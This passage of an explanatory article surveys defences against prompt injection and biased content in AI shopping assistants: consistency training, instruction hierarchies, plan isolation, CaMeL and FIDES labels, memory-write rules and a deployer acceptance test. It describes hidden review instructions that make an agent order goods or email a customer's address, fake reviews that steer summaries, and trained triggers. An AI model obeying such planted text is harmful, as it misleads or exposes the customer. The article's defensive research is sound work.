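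The developer also has to decide which cues are irrelevant to each question. A note that the customer dislikes noise should affect advice about kettles but not about savings accounts. Training only on the savings question could teach the model to ignore the note everywhere. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that their tests for it weren't exhaustive.

The method also trains the model to repeat whatever it does without the cue. If those answers are already slanted or unsafe, the model learns to give such answers more consistently. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model behaved well on the prompt without the cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

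### Consistency between opposing political topics

On political topics, a model's answer may be biased even without a cue, so *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, 2026) compares answers on opposing subjects instead of answers with and without a cue. It uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. The model has to argue separately that each subject is good, bad, right and wrong, with five wordings of each request, which gives 1,000 paired requests.

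One score measures whether the two answers are framed similarly, such as by including the same number of caveats. The other measures how helpful the answers are. Both are necessary because a model could score well on the first by hedging about everything, or on the second by writing propaganda for anyone.

The training rewards follow the same logic. For framing, a judge model places each answer on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the midpoint earns the most. The system multiplies this reward by a score for helpfulness, so a balanced answer with little content earns little. Separate prompts reward helpfulness directly. With about 1,000 training prompts in total, Qwen3-14B changed as follows:

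| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a system prompt asking for even-handedness | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The last two rows show the limits of relying on an instruction. Anthropic's published prompt made Claude's framing more consistent, but it made the answers less helpful by nearly the same amount.

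The judge that scored these results was a different model from the one used in training, but both used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, so the training resembled the test. A separate public test, which checks whether a model helps both sides of a dispute equally, provides more independent evidence. Qwen3-14B's score on that test rose from 82% to 98%.

The method assumes that paired subjects deserve similar treatment. That is reasonable for many political disputes, but one pair is veganism and the carnivore diet, and the evidence for two diets can differ. The definition of balance also depends on the left- and right-leaning examples, which another model wrote. The topics are mainly American, and every test has a single turn, so the results don't show whether a political remark early in a conversation would still bias later answers.

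### Deployers, plain claims and misplaced trust

Ranking instructions by source doesn't protect the user from the deployer, though it protects the deployer from the user and both of them from outsiders. If the kitchen shop tells its assistant to favour the Tarn, a model that follows the ranking more closely will keep to that instruction more reliably when a customer asks for neutral advice. OpenAI also trains models to resist attempts to extract the system prompt, so users will find it harder to discover a hidden instruction unless the company discloses it.

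The hierarchy strengthens the effect of whatever the deployer writes, good or bad, so it can also serve users well. When Guo and colleagues put safety rules in the system prompt, their training cut unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%.

None of these methods determines how much a model should believe what it reads. The training teaches the model not to follow instructions in outside text, but the model must still be able to use facts from that text, so a planted claim that the Tarn is the quietest kettle can still affect its answer. Consistency training could make the model ignore the claim, but it would then also ignore similar claims in honest reviews, just as a detector that blocks the planted claim would block those too.

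The defences also depend on correct labels. Chen and colleagues assume that the software correctly identifies which text to trust and puts it in the right field. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found break this assumption, so even a model that ranks sources perfectly would give their text the same authority as the user's own.

Even when the source of each text is labelled correctly, defences that look strong on fixed tests do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Developers therefore also limit what a misled model can do, for example by keeping task planning separate from reading outside text.

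## Building systems that limit what outside text can change

Some attacks will probably always get through, so it is worth limiting what a misled model can do. A language model lacks the boundary between commands and data that protects databases from SQL injection. David C argues in a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that training, detectors and markers around outside text only encourage a model to behave as if it had that boundary.

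He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts they can fix a language model, so he thinks they should make its mistakes less likely and less harmful.

He therefore recommends using ordinary software, rather than another model, to limit which actions the system can take. When a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't have tools the stranger couldn't use. He also advises developers to log tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually need several attempts, and to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the application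 may not be a good use for a language model.

### One shopping task, three designs

Suppose a customer asks the kitchen shop's assistant what reviewers say about the noise of kettles under £50. The assistant can read reviews, place orders with a stored card and send emails. One review of the Tarn kettle contains a hidden instruction to order five and email the customer's address to a stranger. An ordinary agent chooses its next action with the review in its context, so it may obey the instruction.

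In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out a principle for preventing this. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One way to achieve this is to fix the plan in advance:

1. The model sees the customer's request and the list of tools, but no reviews.
2. It writes a plan: find the kettles under £50, fetch their reviews, summarise the comments on noise, and show the summary.
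3. Software carries out these steps and refuses any others.

The plan contains no order and no email, so the review can't cause either. But a fixed plan doesn't protect the values it uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore counts an injection as successful if it adds a tool call or corrupts one of these values. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can follow the plan correctly and still pay the attacker.

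Another design gives the reviews to a separate model:

1. A privileged model, which has the tools but never sees the reviews, asks whether a particular reviewer found the kettle quiet.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that review.
3. Software accepts only "yes", "no" or "not mentioned" as the answer and passes it to the privileged model.

If the task needs free text, the software stores it under a name such as SUMMARY. The privileged model can use that name to send the text to the customer's screen without reading it.

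Web pages are harder to separate in this way, because an agent has to see a page to use it. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden content, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The protection depends on correctly marking the parts that outsiders wrote. For each of three large websites, 15 to 30 rules were enough to do this.

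The remaining design tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, combines this tracking with a separate reader. Its privileged model turns the request into a short program. As the program runs, CaMeL records where every value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before each tool call.

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses simpler labels. With 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, a result made from several inputs gets the label:

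$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \max(\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_n)$$

In the kettle example, a price from the shop's catalogue has label 0 and a review has label 1, so a comparison based on both has label 1. The shop could allow text with label 1 in the body of an email but require label 0 for the recipient and for the product in an order.

### Security and lost usefulness

Developers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the kinds of attack it was designed to stop succeeded.

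Later tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with two systems that interfere less with an agent's normal way of working. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks and compared it with their own system, Randori. The table also includes Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, which combines a fixed plan with labels:

| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
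|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, SecureClaw comparison | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without its policy checks | 0.4% | 66.7% |
| | CaMeL with its policy checks | 0% | 37.5% |
| | Randori | 0.5% | 75.0% |
| All tasks, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA with a fixed plan only | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| | SPA with a fixed plan and labels | 0% | 29.0% |

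Only figures from the same test are comparable, since the models and adaptations differ between tests. In the banking and SPA tests, keeping outside text away from the planner stopped nearly all the attacks. The checks on data stopped the rest, but they also blocked many legitimate tasks. In SPA, about 53% of runs ended because a check rejected the plan, usually for using outside data in a sensitive action. Paying a bill requires using outside data this way, since the amount and account number come from the bill.

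These results probably understate the value of the data checks. About two thirds of the banking attacks needed a tool call that would never be in the plan for the customer's task, so isolating the planner was enough to stop them. It would not stop an attacker who changed only the account number on a bill, because the plan would already include the payment.

Randori stays more useful by letting the planner approve certain uses of outside data in advance. Both successful attacks on it replaced the contents of a file that the user had asked the agent to read and use to make a payment. Garby and colleagues point out that the software can block all such payments, but it can't use a bill's origin to distinguish a false bill from a real one.

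Protection can also increase the number of tokens each task uses. On the median task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A newer design for small models, *CapLite* (2026), used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent and 93,700 for CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that CaMeL also requires someone to document the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes its program before seeing any results.

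Hiding parts of a page was cheaper. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on ten invented websites and found that agents completed as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less than before, apparently because the agent had less clutter to read.

Most of these figures come from fixed lists of attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an attack adapted to Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack template, so stronger attacks may succeed more often.

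### The order is safe, but the summary may not be

All three designs can stop the hidden instruction from ordering five kettles or sending the customer's address to a stranger. But a planted review can still change the summary the customer reads. If one quarantined model reads all the reviews together and writes the summary, a single instruction can make the model praise the Tarn. Rules about orders or emails don't apply, because the system is only showing the summary the customer asked for.

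The success rates for these systems often leave out this kind of steering. When Costa and colleagues kept untrusted results out of the planner's sight and enforced their policies, AgentDojo still counted 14 successful attacks, all in the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues reduced that count to zero by excluding cases in which a check had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had changed only the agent's text. Several teams also excluded a case that the benchmark counted as a successful attack because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of unauthorised actions, but they can hide attacks that aim only to change what an assistant says, such as a company getting it to praise the company's kettle.

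Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar assistant that summarises product reviews. They recommend that a model read each review separately and sort it into fixed categories, and that ordinary software then count the results. Suppose 24 of the Tarn's 40 honest reviews (60%) call it quiet, while 26 of a rival kettle's 40 (65%) do. An added review with a hidden instruction can change only its own category, so the Tarn's score rises only to 25 of 41 (61%), still below the rival's.

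But the maker of the Tarn can also post ordinary-looking fake reviews that call the kettle quiet. Six are enough to put it ahead, with 30 of 46, or 65.2%. The software still follows the plan, every answer is in the right format, and none of the reviews contains an instruction.

Restricting the quarantined model to yes or no doesn't solve this either. A single yes is too short to carry an instruction to place an order, but it can still be the wrong answer when the question is whether the Tarn is the quietest kettle.

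Biased content can also lead to an action that passes every check. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to order the quietest kettle. A strict policy would block the order, because the choice depends on untrusted reviews. The usual remedy is to ask the customer to confirm. She reads a summary based on the six fake reviews and approves the Tarn. The policy then allows the order, even though the fake reviews determined her choice.

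### Measures against biased content

Reducing bias in the summary requires changing what the model reads or how much one source can influence it. These measures have less supporting evidence than the action checks, and none guarantees a fair answer.

A shop that asks the model to judge many products can have it judge each one in a fresh context, which Temkit recommends as the simplest way to keep earlier verdicts from influencing later ones. The shop then pays to process the system prompt again for every item, and a fresh context does not remove bias in the item itself.

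Balancing the sources has more direct support, since it reduced the slant of answers more than an instruction did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. However, someone has to decide which views deserve to be included. A balanced set is a good way to present a political dispute, but it could give a baseless health claim the same weight as the evidence against it.

Adding more text without selecting it is less effective. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three systems that write reports from web searches. A passage planted at the end of a long Reddit thread made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of the text the systems retrieved, but when it reached them, 30 to 53% of their reports mentioned its content, depending on the system. Ten pages that repeat the same press release also count as only one independent source.

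Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed hidden instructions less often in structured snapshots of a page than in plain text. Keeping the page's structure could also help with claims that contain no instructions, if the software uses the structure to label text as a customer review, an advertisement or the maker's description. The model still has to give those labels the right weight, and structured pages use more tokens.

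For an important recommendation, the software can also compare answers with and without each source. With five sources, this takes six answers instead of one. If the recommendation changes when one page is missing, the assistant can tell the customer which page the advice depends on. This works best for text with a large effect. Like any test that removes one source at a time, it can miss the influence of text that appears in more than one source.

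### Rules for writing to memory

A memory needs stricter rules than a page, because it can affect many later conversations. Because of links like those Microsoft found, the software also can't assume that everything in the user's text box came from the user. A deployer could adopt the following rules:

1. Only the user can start a memory write, by typing the request or choosing to save something. A web page, a document or a link with a ready-made prompt can't.
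2. Before saving, the software shows the exact text of the note and where it came from. The note is saved only if the user approves it.
3. The software stores the source and date with the note and treats a note from outside text as outside text in every later conversation.
4. Notes about which company to recommend or which website to trust need the user's own wording.
5. Every note has an expiry date, with a shorter period for notes based on outside text.

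The software has to enforce these rules, since a misled model could skip them. Girrens and Wang tested the third rule with SPA, which keeps the trust label of each stored result and, in later requests, gives its planner only a description of the result, not its content. Attacks spread over several requests succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the labels reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%.

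The labels seem to add little security here, since the rate was already 0.3% without them. Girrens and Wang caution that their attack barely tested planted memories. Their tasks also concern actions, so the results don't show whether a labelled note would influence a recommendation less.

The evidence for asking the user first is indirect. Nikolić and colleagues let agents receive free text from a quarantined model if the user approved it. On tasks in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, this brought the completion rate back to that of undefended agents. The experiment didn't measure whether people notice a slanted sentence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The assistant should therefore propose few notes, so that users pay attention to each request.

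Expiry dates limit how many conversations a planted note can affect. If a customer has ten conversations a month, the note could affect 120 of them in a year, but only ten if it expires after 30 days. However, useful notes expire too. Losing a note that a customer dislikes noise does little harm, but the assistant should ask the customer before it deletes a note about an allergy.

### Which measures help with which route

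The designs for protecting actions assume that some text is trustworthy. Costa and colleagues trust the system message, the user's message and the model itself, so their labels don't protect against a biased deployer or a prompt the user copied from a stranger. A model with a trigger trained into it could also write a bad plan before it reads any outside text. Checks built into the tools can still limit its actions if the plan can't override them.

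| Route | Measures that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A record of the full context, review by a second person, and a paired test on unrelated topics after every edit | A slant that the deployer wants |
| Shared prompt | Rewriting it in one's own words, testing several paraphrases, and labelling pasted text as outside text | Small effects of wording that nobody notices |
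| Web page | A fixed plan, a separate reader, source labels, a model trained to resist injections, balanced sources, page structure, and comparing answers without the page | Plausible claims that several pages repeat |
| Memory | Approval before saving, stored sources, expiry dates, and comparing answers with memory off | Notes that the user approved without seeing the problem |
| Trained trigger | Comparison with an earlier version or another model, checks inside the tools, and a report to the developer | Reactions to phrases or topics that nobody tested |

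### An acceptance test

A deployer can test whether an assistant is adequately protected before customers use it. The deployer should write down the limits for an acceptable result before the test begins, because it is tempting to accept any result afterward.

1. Save the complete context of several realistic conversations and identify who wrote each part. The assistant fails if nobody can account for a part.
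2. Instruct the model to obey every command it finds in outside text, then give it pages with harmful commands. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) tested a web agent in this way to see what a fooled agent could still do. To pass, the software must block every unauthorised purchase, message and memory write, or ask the user first.
3. Remove that instruction and have someone who knows the defences attack the system, revising each attempt after it fails. No attempt should cause an unauthorised action.
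4. In a test copy of the search results, add a favourable page about a kettle that already has several reviews. Ask the same questions with and without the page, and do the same with an unfavourable one. The assistant passes if the 95% interval for each shift stays within the agreed limit, such as five percentage points.
5. Try to create a memory through a link, a web page and a document. Nothing should be saved without the user's approval, and the approval request should show the exact text and its source.
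6. Run the paired test on the system prompt, using questions on unrelated topics and the same kind of limit.
7. Repeat the assistant's ordinary tasks and check that it still completes enough of them to be useful.

The number of attempts in step 3 determines how much a perfect result means. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the upper end of a standard 95% interval for the true success rate is about:

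$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

If all 47 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.6%. It takes about 380 failed attempts to bring that upper limit below 1%. Revised versions of one attack are not independent, so the tester needs many different attacks.

Step 4 can't require a shift of zero, since an honest new review should be able to change the answer. The limit depends on the harm a wrong answer could do, so it should be lower for medicines than for kettles.

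The deployer should repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the tools change. If the assistant fails step 2, the deployer should remove the tools that caused the failure until the software can control them. If the assistant fails only step 4, the shop can still use it to find and quote reviews, but the assistant should name each review's author and stop recommending a kettle.
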